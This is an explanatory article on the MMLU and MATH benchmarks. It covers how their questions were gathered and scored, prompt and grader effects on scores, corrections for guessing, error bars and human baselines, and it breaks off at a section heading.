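# MMLU and MATH: what two benchmarks show about language models' quantitative reasoning

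## Language models and tests of quantitative reasoning

Researchers use two sets of exam questions, MMLU and MATH, to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. It is meant to measure how much a model has learned from its training text and can apply. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, meant to test problem solving rather than routine calculation. A model has to write each answer instead of picking it from a list.

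The best models of the time answered fewer than half of the MMLU questions and fewer than 7% of the MATH problems correctly. Leading models of 2026 score near the maximum on both, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports several above 90% on MMLU. Determining what such scores show about a model's reasoning is harder than measuring them.

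### How a language model answers a question

A language model is a program trained to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. It produces both essays and single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions this way. A model can complete "7 × 8 =" correctly without containing anything like a calculator, as long as "56" is the most likely continuation.

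The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining, when the model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text. The training procedure keeps shifting the parameters slightly so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters that went through 300 billion tokens in pretraining. GPT-3 was also the largest model in the first trials of both MMLU and MATH. About 60% of its training text came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from other web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia, which the model went through more than three times. Pretraining included no separate mathematics course, so GPT-3 learned what it did about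 fractions because they appear in text and a model that can handle them predicts that text better.

There are two common ways to get a pretrained model to do a particular job. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of that job, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them with the right answers attached, and it changes the parameters. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters alone. The tester puts a few solved examples into the model's input (the prompt), adds the new question, and lets the model continue the text. A short prompt in the style of MMLU might look like this:

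```
The following are multiple-choice questions about arithmetic.

What is 15% of 60?
(A) 6   (B) 9   (C) 12   (D) 15
Answer: B

A train covers 150 km in 2 hours. What is its average speed in km/h?
(A) 50   (B) 60   (C) 75   (D) 300
Answer: C

How many whole numbers are there from 12 to 40, counting both ends?
(A) 27   (B) 28   (C) 29   (D) 52
Answer:
```

A model that continues the pattern will produce a letter. The correct one is C, and B is the result of subtracting 12 from 40 and forgetting that both ends count. Because the answer is the next token, the model has to do any counting while computing that one token.

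Solved examples in the prompt can raise a model's score without any change to its parameters. One of the tests that Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3, called LAMBADA, consists of passages with the last word missing. GPT-3 gave the right word 76% of the time without examples, and 86% of the time when the testers recast the task as filling in a blank and put solved examples first. Brown and colleagues thought the likely explanation was that, without examples, nothing shows that the passage must end after exactly one word, so the model also gives probability to continuations that are good English but wrong for the test. A low score can therefore come from an unclear format as well as from a missing ability. Brown and colleagues also left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one it met in pretraining, a difference that matters a good deal for mathematics.

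### Five steps from problem to answer

Quantitative reasoning means getting from a problem in words and symbols to a correct number or formula. It can be split into five steps: reading the problem, recalling the relevant facts, choosing a method, carrying it out, and stating the answer.

One sample problem in the MATH paper is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. Solving it involves five steps. The solver first has to notice the word "identical", since counting pairs among six distinct marbles gives 15. The solver then recalls that there are six ways to choose two things from four, and decides to count pairs of yellow marbles separately from pairs of different colours. Carrying out this method gives one yellow pair and six pairs of different colours. Finally, the solver has to state the answer, 7, in a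 form that the marker will accept.

In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) listed the skills a person uses on an algebra exercise: parsing the characters into numbers, operators and words, planning the order of operations, running small procedures such as addition and multiplication, holding intermediate values in memory, and applying rules. In the MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues instead defined problem-solving ability as analysing a problem, choosing good heuristics from a large set of possibilities and chaining them together. Heuristics are rules of thumb that people try when no standard procedure fits, and for these the paper cites a 1945 work by the mathematician George Pólya.

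The five steps describe the task, not what happens inside a model, which might produce "7" without doing anything that corresponds to them. They are still useful for locating mistakes, because a wrong answer often shows where the error occurred. An answer of 15 points to a misreading of the problem, while 6 suggests a method that left out the pair of yellow marbles. A right answer is less informative, because a model could reach 7 by counting correctly, guessing, or recalling the page on which the problem appeared.

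### Why researchers wanted a new test in 2020

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring, which lets researchers compare models. A prominent benchmark for English text was GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed it to favour models that apply general knowledge of English across tasks. It combined results from nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, into a single score.

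GLUE remained a useful test of language models for about a year. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 on it and Google's BERT scored 80.2. By early July 2019 the best score was 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for people with no special expertise. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) reported these figures and introduced a replacement benchmark, which kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six new ones. In one of the new tasks, the model reads that somebody's body cast a shadow over the grass and has to decide whether the cause was the sun rising or the grass being cut. The designers wanted tasks that were too hard for the systems of the day but that most college-educated English speakers could do, so they left out anything that required specialist knowledge, such as medical notes or scientific papers.

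A language model soon came close to the human score on SuperGLUE too. In October 2019, five months after the benchmark's release, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced Google's T5 model, reported a score of 88.9, compared with 89.8 for people. The gaps were larger on some individual tasks. T5 scored much higher than people on two reading-comprehension tasks, which made its developers suspect that the scoring favoured machine-made answers. On two other tasks, including the shadow-on-the-grass kind, people made no mistakes, while T5 got 5% to 6% of the questions wrong.

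Hendrycks and colleagues opened the MMLU paper with this history. They argued that models were still well below people at understanding language as a whole, so benchmarks on which the two looked equal had to be missing something important. They suggested it was the specialist knowledge that the SuperGLUE designers had deliberately left out. Models are pretrained on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but hardly any existing test measured what they had retained about chemistry or contract law. MMLU therefore covers subjects that people have to study. It also has no training set of the usual kind, with thousands of examples, because the aim was to measure what a model had learned in pretraining, and a model first trained on thousands of questions from the test's own source can learn quirks of those questions instead.

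### From exercises to competition problems

MMLU is broad, and only a few hundred of its questions are about mathematics. Researchers who wanted to test mathematics in depth already had a much larger supply of questions. Saxton and colleagues at DeepMind had written programs that generate school exercises. Their set, DeepMind Mathematics, covers arithmetic, algebra, probability, some calculus and other topics, mostly from a national school curriculum up to age 16, with two million training questions for each type of exercise. The programs usually pick the answer first and work backwards to a question. A model's answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected one character for character.

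Typical items require the solver to divide 1136975704 by −142121963, or to find *k*(0) when *k*(*u*) = *u*² + *u* − 4. Longer items include finding *g*(*h*(*f*(*x*))) given *f*(*x*) = 2*x* + 3, *g*(*x*) = 7*x* − 4 and *h*(*x*) = −5*x* − 8. Putting *f* into *h* gives −10*x* − 23, and putting that into *g* gives −70*x* − 165. These calculations take work, and one sign error makes the answer wrong. But the notation specifies what to do and in which order, so the exercises hardly test choosing a method, which is one of the five steps.

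Saxton and colleagues had reasoned that a model would struggle to do well across so many types of exercise without at least some of the skills on their list. They added separate tests with larger numbers and longer chains of functions to see whether a model could go beyond the exercises it was trained on. By 2020 large models could solve the vast majority of the exercises, apart from those with astronomically large numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues called such exercises "plug-and-chug", meaning that the solver puts values into a known procedure and follows it. They treated success at them as a different ability from problem solving, rather than as a sign that the models had acquired the skills on the list.

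A problem from MATH, by comparison, asks for the product of the real parts of the two complex solutions to *x*² + 2*x* = *i*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Almost any student who has studied complex numbers can understand the question, and the quadratic formula is well known, but the formula gives solutions that contain the square root of a complex number, so their real parts aren't obvious. The published solution adds 1 to both sides to get (*x* + 1)² = 1 + *i*, rewrites 1 + *i* as a length and an angle, halves the angle to take the square root, and then uses a trigonometric identity to reduce the product to (1 − √2)/2. None of these steps are in the wording of the problem, so a solver has to find them, and may well start with something that doesn't help, such as the product of the solutions themselves, which is easy to read off the equation.

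The two kinds of test are difficult for different reasons. A wrong answer on a generated exercise usually means the solver had trouble carrying out a known procedure. On a competition problem, the solver may do every calculation correctly and still fail because the chosen approach does not lead to a solution.

### From a score to a conclusion

A benchmark often tests less than its name suggests. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces how GLUE and SuperGLUE, which consist of a handful of English tasks, came to serve as markers of progress for all of language processing. Evidence against this use was available from the start, because GLUE came with a separate diagnostic set of sentence pairs that experts had written to test points of logic and grammar such as double negation. In 2019, when the best models had overtaken people on GLUE's main score, they scored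 0.42 on the diagnostic set's measure of agreement with the correct labels, while people averaged 0.80. The models performed at or below chance on some of the phenomena tested.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) now lists MMLU, along with the older SuperGLUE, among the long-running benchmarks on which leading models match or exceed people. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 could barely separate the top models any more. They point out that this can happen because the models have mastered the task, or because the test is too small or too shallow to detect their remaining weaknesses.

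MMLU and MATH are difficult to interpret as tests of quantitative reasoning because they score only the last of the five steps, which is a letter on MMLU and a final expression on MATH. A model can get the mark by reading, recalling, choosing and calculating correctly, but also by reproducing a solution from its training text or, on MMLU, by ruling out three implausible options. The official answer is also occasionally wrong. A score of 95% therefore does not show how many of the marks came from working through the problems correctly.

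## How MMLU's questions were collected and scored

Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free sources on the web. Hendrycks and colleagues mention practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, an admission test for graduate schools, and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Other questions came from undergraduate courses and material for readers of Oxford University Press books. Existing exam questions have a realistic level of difficulty, but they were already online, so they could end up in a model's pretraining data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts 13.8% of MMLU's questions as contaminated.

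Every question has four options, one of which is correct. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this format because free text is hard to score and there was no standard way to score it.

The students gathered 15,908 questions, and the researchers split them into three parts. Five questions per subject are the solved examples in prompts, 1,540 validation questions are for trying out settings, and 14,079 test questions are for scoring. These numbers add up to 15,904, and the paper does not explain the difference of four. The released test set is slightly smaller, with 14,042 questions according to *MMLU* in the documentation for EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks. The 37 missing questions are about a quarter of one percent of the test, so they hardly affect the overall score.

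The download also includes 99,842 training questions, as listed in TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test*, for models that can't learn from examples in a prompt. These come from older multiple-choice tests, not from MMLU's own sources. The questions refer to human knowledge as of January 1, 2020, according to the data's notes, as reproduced by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The date matters for questions about vaccination rates but not for questions about algebra.

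### The quantitative subjects

Six of the 57 subjects mainly test mathematics, statistics or logic. Econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic data, is closely related. The table gives the number of questions for each subject in the released test set, with topics and groups from the MMLU paper.

| Subject | Test questions | Topics include | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 378 | word problems, multiplication, remainders | STEM |
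| High-school mathematics | 270 | algebra, trigonometry, calculus | STEM |
| High-school statistics | 216 | random variables, sampling distributions | STEM |
| Formal logic | 126 | propositions, predicate logic | Humanities |
| Econometrics | 114 | volatility, forecasting | Social sciences |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | groups, rings, fields | STEM |
| College mathematics | 100 | differential equations, real analysis, combinatorics | STEM |

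The questions vary in how much calculation they need. In one elementary item, 30 basketball players are split into teams of 5, and the solver must pick the statement that correctly explains how to find the number of teams. The correct option is to divide 30 by 5 to get 6. The options already contain the results, so the solver only has to choose the method. In a high-school item, three lights blink every two, three and five seconds during a seven-minute dance, and the solver must count how many times they all blink together. This happens every 30 seconds, which makes 14 times after the start, or 15 including the start. The options are 3, 15, 6 and 5, so a solver who got 14 by forgetting the start would probably notice the mistake.

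A college mathematics item that needs almost no arithmetic asks which of three statements must hold for every 2 × 2 matrix *A* of real numbers. The true one is that the determinant of *A*² is never negative, since it is the square of the determinant of *A*. Another statement is that *A*² has two distinct eigenvalues whenever *A* does. The solver has to reject it by thinking of a counterexample, such as a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and −1, which both become 1 when squared.

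The seven subjects in the table have 1,304 test questions in total, about 9% of all MMLU test questions. Professional law alone has 1,534. In an average over all questions, a ten-point gain in professional law raises the overall score by about 1.1 points, while the same gain in college mathematics raises it by 0.07. A model could therefore improve a great deal at college mathematics without any visible change in its MMLU score.

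The average for STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) is also a poor substitute for a mathematics score. It leaves out econometrics, as well as formal logic, which the paper treats as part of philosophy. It includes anatomy, biology and computer security, and only about a third of its questions come from the five mathematics and statistics subjects. Measuring quantitative reasoning therefore requires the separate subject scores.

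### From the prompt to the mark

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 with few-shot prompting. Each prompt starts with the header "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about" and the name of the subject. Five solved examples follow, the same five for every question in that subject. The prompt ends with the new question, its four options and the word "Answer:".

The program then compares the model's probabilities for only four possible next tokens, A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable as the model's answer. The model's score, or accuracy, is the share of questions on which this letter matches the answer key, the list of answers the benchmark counts as correct.

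Suppose a model gives 4% probability to A, 3% to B, 9% to C, 2% to D and 82% to other tokens. If the correct answer is C, the model is scored as correct, although it would most likely have written something else if allowed to continue the text. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* illustrates this with a model whose most probable continuation was the word "Zygote". Solved examples in the prompt make such cases rarer. The scoring also ignores confidence, so a correct answer with 9% probability counts as much as one with 99%.

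One high-school mathematics question in the MMLU paper uses invented units. It states that 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and asks how many daps equal 42 baps. The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30. A person would probably convert in two stages:

- 42 baps are 14 × 3 baps, which equal 14 × 5 = 70 yaps.
- 70 yaps are 10 × 7 yaps, which equal 10 × 4 = 40 daps.

The answer is 40, option C. GPT-3 had to answer without writing out any of this working, including the intermediate result of 70. This is called direct answering.

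GPT-3 chose C on this question, but that is weak evidence that it carried out the conversion. A random guess is right one time in four, and a rough estimate is enough to find the answer. Four daps equal 7 yaps, which equal 4.2 baps, so the answer must be slightly below 42, and only one option is close to that.

### Different programs, different scores

Other groups have written their own programs for running MMLU, and the same model can score very differently depending on which is used. Hugging Face compared the original program with two of these after people noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower on Hugging Face's leaderboard than in Meta's paper. The largest LLaMA model scored 63.6% with the original program. A program from HELM, a Stanford project for testing language models, had the model generate a token and checked whether it was the right letter, which produced a score of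 63.7%. A program from the non-profit EleutherAI compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, letter and text together, and the score fell to 48.8%.

The scoring rule also changed the models' ranking. Falcon-40B beat the largest LLaMA model by about four points under EleutherAI's rule but lost to it by about eight under the original. EleutherAI has since changed its program to match the original.

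Reading a generated letter is practical because many companies give outsiders access to a model's text but not to its token probabilities, as Mai and Liang (2024) explain in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. They ran the whole test on 25 models with prompts as uniform as they could make them. Some scores differed from the developers' reported scores by as much as 5 points. Anthropic's Claude 3 models answered the standard prompt in full sentences until the testers added an instruction to answer with a single letter.

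Some developers also changed how models answer the questions. Google reported a score of 90.04% for its Gemini Ultra model using a method that uses a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before its final answer. The same model scored 83.7% with the usual five examples and no written reasoning. EvalScope now tells models to think step by step by default. A recent MMLU score can therefore come from a quite different testing method than GPT-3's 2020 score, even though the questions are the same.

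### Correcting for guesses

A model that guesses at random on MMLU will get about 25%, so a raw score overstates what it knows. A simple correction assumes that the model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among all four options on the rest. Its expected accuracy *a* is then

*a* = *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*),

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*a* − 0.25) / 0.75.

GPT-3's overall score of 43.9% becomes about 25%. The correction shrinks as scores rise, and 90% becomes about 87%.

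School tests have long used this idea. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) gives the classic version, which takes the number of right answers and subtracts the number of wrong answers divided by one less than the number of options. Someone who guesses on 40 four-option questions should get 10 right and 30 wrong, for a corrected score of 10 − 30/3 = 0. When nobody skips a question, as on MMLU, the classic version and the formula for *k* are equivalent.

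The correction's weak point is its assumption that a test-taker either knows the answer or knows nothing. In Frary's example, a person who knows none of the answers to 15 questions but can rule out one wrong option on each should get 5 right by guessing among the other three. The corrected score is then 1⅔ instead of zero. Similarly, a model could score 43.9% on MMLU without being sure of any answer, by narrowing about three-quarters of the questions to two options and then guessing. False beliefs lower the score, since a model that is confidently wrong does worse than one that guesses.

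For this reason, Frary calls "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer. A corrected score does not estimate how the person would have done if they had to write the answers. The correction also doesn't change the order of the models on MMLU, because it applies the same linear formula to every score.

Rescaling scores so that random guessing counts as zero makes different kinds of tests easier to compare. Guessing produces a score of 25% on MMLU, but on MATH, where the model has to write the answer, 25% means solving a quarter of the problems. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes how the company rescaled its multiple-choice results this way before averaging them with results from written tests. Without this step, a model could move up the ranking through points that random guessing would also have earned.

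### How much a score varies by chance

A different set of 100 college mathematics questions would have given each model a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is then

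SE = √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*),

where *a* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions. GPT-3 scored 35% in college mathematics. With 100 questions this gives √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from about 26% to 44%. That range barely excludes blind guessing. Over the whole test, the standard error of GPT-3's 43.9% is only 0.4 points.

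Comparing two models on one small subject is even harder. If both score around 35% on 100 questions and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 6.7 points, so they need to be about 13 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question instead. Models tend to miss the same questions, and this comparison can cancel out the variation they share. If their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 4.8 points.

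The formula works poorly on small tests and when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. A model that answers all 100 abstract algebra questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, as if its score were certain. Bowyer and colleagues prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from about 96% to 100%. They also advise treating the parts of a large benchmark separately, so MMLU's 14,000 questions don't make its abstract algebra score more precise.

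No version of the formula accounts for how the students chose the questions. They used questions that were available for free, which are not a random sample of college mathematics.

Even a difference too large to be due to chance may not hold across subjects. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) compared pairs of the 20 best models on HELM's MMLU leaderboard. Oh checked whether the model with the higher average also won in more than 60% of subjects, whether its lead was more than negligible relative to the variation between subjects, and whether it stayed ahead when up to a fifth of the subjects were removed. More than 30% of the pairs failed at least one of these checks, even when Oh loosened any one of the thresholds. The problem was worst among the top ten models.

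### The human scores

Hendrycks and colleagues give two human scores for comparison, 55 points apart. People without special expertise, recruited through Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, got 34.5%, or about 13% with the correction for guessing. Their score is low because the test asks about law, medicine and college physics, and few people have studied all of them.

The other figure, 89.8%, is an estimate of expert performance. No group of experts sat the test. The researchers looked for the 95th-percentile score, which is better than 95% of candidates achieve, on the real exams the questions came from. For the medical licensing exam, this was around 87%. Where they couldn't find this score, they made what they call an educated guess. They then combined the results into one number.

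The estimate therefore describes an imaginary person, or a panel of specialists, near the top of every field. This standard is demanding but imprecise, and a model that scores 91% has not outscored a specific person or panel. Both human figures are also averages over the whole test, so neither shows how well a mathematician or a good student would do on the 100 college mathematics questions.

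## How MATH's problems were collected and scored

Scoring MATH, short for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics, requires a program to decide whether two differently written answers are the same. MMLU avoids this difficulty by giving four options for each question.

### Where the problems came from

Hendrycks and colleagues took the problems from American school competitions, including the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME. The two AMC contests are multiple-choice, and high scorers go on to the AIME, a three-hour exam of 15 problems. The MATH paper says many of the problems are available in a contest archive on the website of Art of Problem Solving, a company that teaches competition mathematics.

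Art of Problem Solving (2025) gave a different account in a January 2025 takedown notice, which Hugging Face published. The company wrote that MATH appeared to come entirely from Alcumus, its online practice system. A script had matched over 10,000 of the 12,500 problems to current Alcumus problems with a text-similarity score of 95 or above. The company thought the rest might include older or slightly reformatted versions of its problems. Some Alcumus problems come from contests, with permission, and the company's staff wrote others, as well as all the solutions.

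In April 2019, a staff member wrote one of the matching problems, which is to find the smallest possible dot product of two vectors with lengths 3 and 4. The dot product is 12 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors, so the answer is −12. This is routine for anyone who knows the formula, but it is in the middle of MATH's difficulty scale. So at least some of MATH didn't come from competitions and resembles the plug-and-chug exercises that its designers wanted to move beyond, though the notice doesn't include a figure for how much.

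The MATH paper had defended the copying in advance. It attributed the problems to the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the AMC contests, and argued that the association had lost its rights by letting others sell the problems for decades. It also appealed to fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying for purposes such as research. Art of Problem Solving complained about the copying of solutions and problems that its own staff wrote, which the first argument does not cover.

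Hugging Face disabled access to the dataset, but its *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* is still online and links to the takedown notice. A takedown of this kind does not establish who is right, and it didn't stop researchers from using MATH. On January 10, 2025, after the GitHub user Chenxi622 asked for help with a program that relied on the missing data, a contributor suggested another copy under EleutherAI's name.

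### Subjects and difficulty levels

Hendrycks and colleagues divided the problems into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each problem has a full written solution, so developers can fine-tune a model on the worked steps as well as the final answers. The seven subjects are prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, geometry, precalculus, number theory, and counting and probability.

Each problem also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, following Art of Problem Solving's ratings. Within each subject, the problems people find easiest are level 1 and the hardest are level 5, so a level-5 problem in prealgebra may be easier than a level-3 problem in precalculus. As a rough guide, the first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger students, are often level 1, while AIME problems are level 5.

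In a level-1 problem on Hugging Face's dataset card, a three-part spinner lands on A with probability 1/3 and on B with probability 5/12, and the solver must find the probability that it lands on C. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the answer is 1/4.

The problem about Tom's marbles (one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow) takes a little more thought. The different pairs are few enough to list:

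- two yellow marbles: 1 pair
- two different colours: red–green, red–blue, red–yellow, green–blue, green–yellow and blue–yellow, which makes 6 pairs

The total is 7.

A level-5 problem defines an unfamiliar operation, written #, by three rules that hold for all real numbers *r* and *s*:

- *r* # 0 = *r*
- *r* # *s* = *s* # *r*
- (*r* + 1) # *s* = (*r* # *s*) + *s* + 1

The solver has to find 11 # 5. One way is to start with 0 # 5, which equals 5 # 0 = 5 by the first two rules. By the third rule, with *s* = 5, raising the first number by 1 adds 6 to the result. Going from 0 to 11 takes eleven such steps, so 11 # 5 = 5 + 11 × 6 = 71. The arithmetic is easier than in many of the generated exercises described earlier, but the problem is hard because the solver has to think of starting at 0 # 5 without a hint.

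### Turning figures into text

The problems and solutions are written in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which mathematicians write formulas as plain text. The fraction two-thirds is `\frac{2}{3}`. Diagrams are written in Asymptote, a language for describing drawings. The command `draw((1,0)--(1,-2));` draws a vertical line two units long. Models that can read only text can therefore attempt geometry problems with figures.

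Reading drawing commands is a different task from looking at a picture, and the commands can be misleading. One MATH problem, which according to the takedown notice comes from a 2005 contest for middle-school students, is about a circular fountain. A 16-foot plank connects two points on the edge, and a 10-foot plank runs from its midpoint to the centre. Half of the first plank meets the second at a right angle, so the square of the radius is 8² + 10² = 164, and the area is 164π square feet. In the Asymptote code, however, the circle's radius and the longer plank's length are both 10. The drawing is not to scale, so a model that treated its coordinates as measurements would get the wrong answer.

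### Finding and comparing answers

Every official solution puts its final answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, which draws a frame around it. The marbles solution, for example, ends with `\boxed{7}`. If a model follows the same convention, its working can be any length, because the grading program compares only the contents of the box with the answer key. A right answer therefore gets the mark even if the working is wrong.

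Hendrycks and colleagues gave the answers a consistent form so that they could grade by exact match, which requires the same characters in the same order. Probabilities are simplified fractions. Fractions use the `\frac` command, except inside matrices, where they are written as x/y. A coefficient stands directly before its variable, as in 5*x* rather than 5\**x*. Expressions with several variables list them alphabetically, and polynomials start with the highest power.

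The program also removes some differences before comparing answers, a step called normalisation. It ignores spaces, accepts different LaTeX commands for the same fraction, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Factors can come in any order, so 4(*x* + 1)(*x* − 1) matches 4(*x* − 1)(*x* + 1). Units are optional, so 164π is correct for the fountain problem even though the key includes "square feet" inside the box.

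Hendrycks and colleagues thought these rules covered nearly all the equivalent answers that occur in practice. But some equal expressions are written too differently for such rules to match. For example, multiplying the top and bottom of 1/√3 by √3 gives √3/3, but a program that compares characters counts them as different answers.

SymPy, a free software library for algebra, can handle such pairs. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, used it to grade answers from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on technical text. Their program converts both answers into SymPy expressions, subtracts one from the other and simplifies the difference. If the difference is zero, the answers are equal. If SymPy takes more than five seconds, the program marks the answer wrong.

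Lewkowycz and colleagues also normalised the text more thoroughly than the MATH paper did. Their program drops commas from large numbers and removes a long list of words. They built the list by looking through actual answers, so it includes "childrentickets" as well as "dollars" and "inches". Using SymPy after this step raised the medium-sized Minerva model's score from 26.5% to 27.6%, and the other models gained similar or smaller amounts.

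### How far the grader moves the score

The effect can be much larger when a grader fails to find the answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes this failure on a public ranking that used 1,324 level-5 MATH problems. The old grader looked for a sentence from Minerva's prompt, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Many models put the answer in a box, as in MATH's own solutions, and got no marks. The grader also rejected the answer "100%" because it could not read the percent sign.

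Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models with a new program, *Math Verify*. According to its documentation, the program extracts the answer, cleans up units and LaTeX commands, converts the result to SymPy and compares it with the key. Scores rose by an average of 4.66 points, or 61 problems. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. Math Verify also accepts the rounded value 0.333333 for 1/3, so a small part of the gain may come from a looser standard.

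Graders of this type still reject some correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three graders that use hand-written rules, including Hugging Face's, on a DeepSeek model's answers to problems from MATH and three other collections. Over 99% of the answers the graders accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. For example, such rules can fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes. The graders also rejected a larger share of the correct answers from stronger models, which solved more of the problems with complicated answers.

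Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors in *Checking the Checkers*. They cite Cai and colleagues, who found that a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones on MATH-500, a sample of MATH's test problems. At that rate, a model that solved every problem would score about 90%. Gupta and Joshi also cite Lambert and colleagues, who found that changing only the method of extracting the answer can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

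Grading also depends on a program's settings. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) compares graders on pairs of answers that are mathematically equal but written differently. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 such pairs. The audit created these pairs by rewriting answers, so the figure doesn't measure how often the configurations would disagree on a model's ordinary answers.

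A language model can also grade answers, with mixed results. Cai and colleagues found that one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports a much better result for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which judged 113 of 114 constructed MATH-500 cases correctly. Its only mistake was accepting an empty answer. But this test was easier, since 90 of the cases were exact copies of the right answer, plainly different answers or blanks. Only 18 were correct answers written with different notation or spacing.

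Rule-based graders tend to make scores too low, by different amounts for different models. Two models that are a few points apart on MATH may be equally good at mathematics if different programs graded them, or if one formats its answers in a way the grader cannot parse.

### Six people and twenty problems

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 random test problems to six university students in computer science, who had one hour and no calculator. Four of the students had co-written the paper, and the other two were friends or acquaintances of the authors.

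| Participant | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Does not like mathematics | 8 |
| Ambivalent toward mathematics | 13 |
| Likes mathematics | 14 |
| Likes mathematics | 15 |
| Perfect AMC 10 score, several times at the US olympiad | 18 |
| Three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18 |

The hour left three minutes per problem. One question needs only a few seconds: the square of 15 is 225, and the participant must name the other number whose square is 225. Another asks for the smallest value of

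√(58 − 42*x*) + √(149 − 140√(1 − *x*²))

for *x* between −1 and 1. Calculus leads to a messy equation here. A neater approach is to treat *x* as the cosine of an angle. The two roots then become the distances from a point on a circle of radius 7 to the fixed points (3, 0) and (0, 10). Their sum is smallest when the point lies on the straight line between the two fixed points, so the answer is √(3² + 10²) = √109.

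The gold medallist lost marks only through small arithmetic errors. Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that an expert with enough time could in theory get 100%.

Twenty problems give only a rough estimate of how someone would do on all 5,000. For the participant with 8 correct answers, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. Someone whose true accuracy was 19% would have only a 2.5% chance of getting 8 or more right, and someone whose true accuracy was 64% would have the same chance of getting 8 or fewer right. The interval for 18 correct answers runs from about 68% to 99%. The scores are therefore enough to distinguish the weakest participant from the strongest two, but 13, 14 and 15 are too close to rank.

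These intervals also describe only the six individuals. Later comparisons of a model's score with "human performance" use either the 40% scored by one computer science student who dislikes mathematics or the 90% scored by one olympiad champion. The paper calls its own comparison rough. Still, its scores come from people who took the actual test, unlike MMLU's estimate of expert performance.

### The 500-problem sample

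Most later studies report results on MATH-500, a random sample of 500 of the 5,000 test problems. OpenAI researchers created it in 2023 while comparing whether a model learns to solve MATH problems better from feedback on each step or from feedback on the final answer only. They wanted more training problems than the original 7,500, so they moved the other 4,500 test problems into their training set.

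A smaller test takes less compute to run but is less precise. For a model that scores 90%, the standard error is about 1.3 points on MATH-500 and 0.4 points on the full test. The new division also makes full-test results harder to interpret for a model trained on the OpenAI team's problems, because those problems include nine-tenths of the full test.

### A practice corpus for the basics

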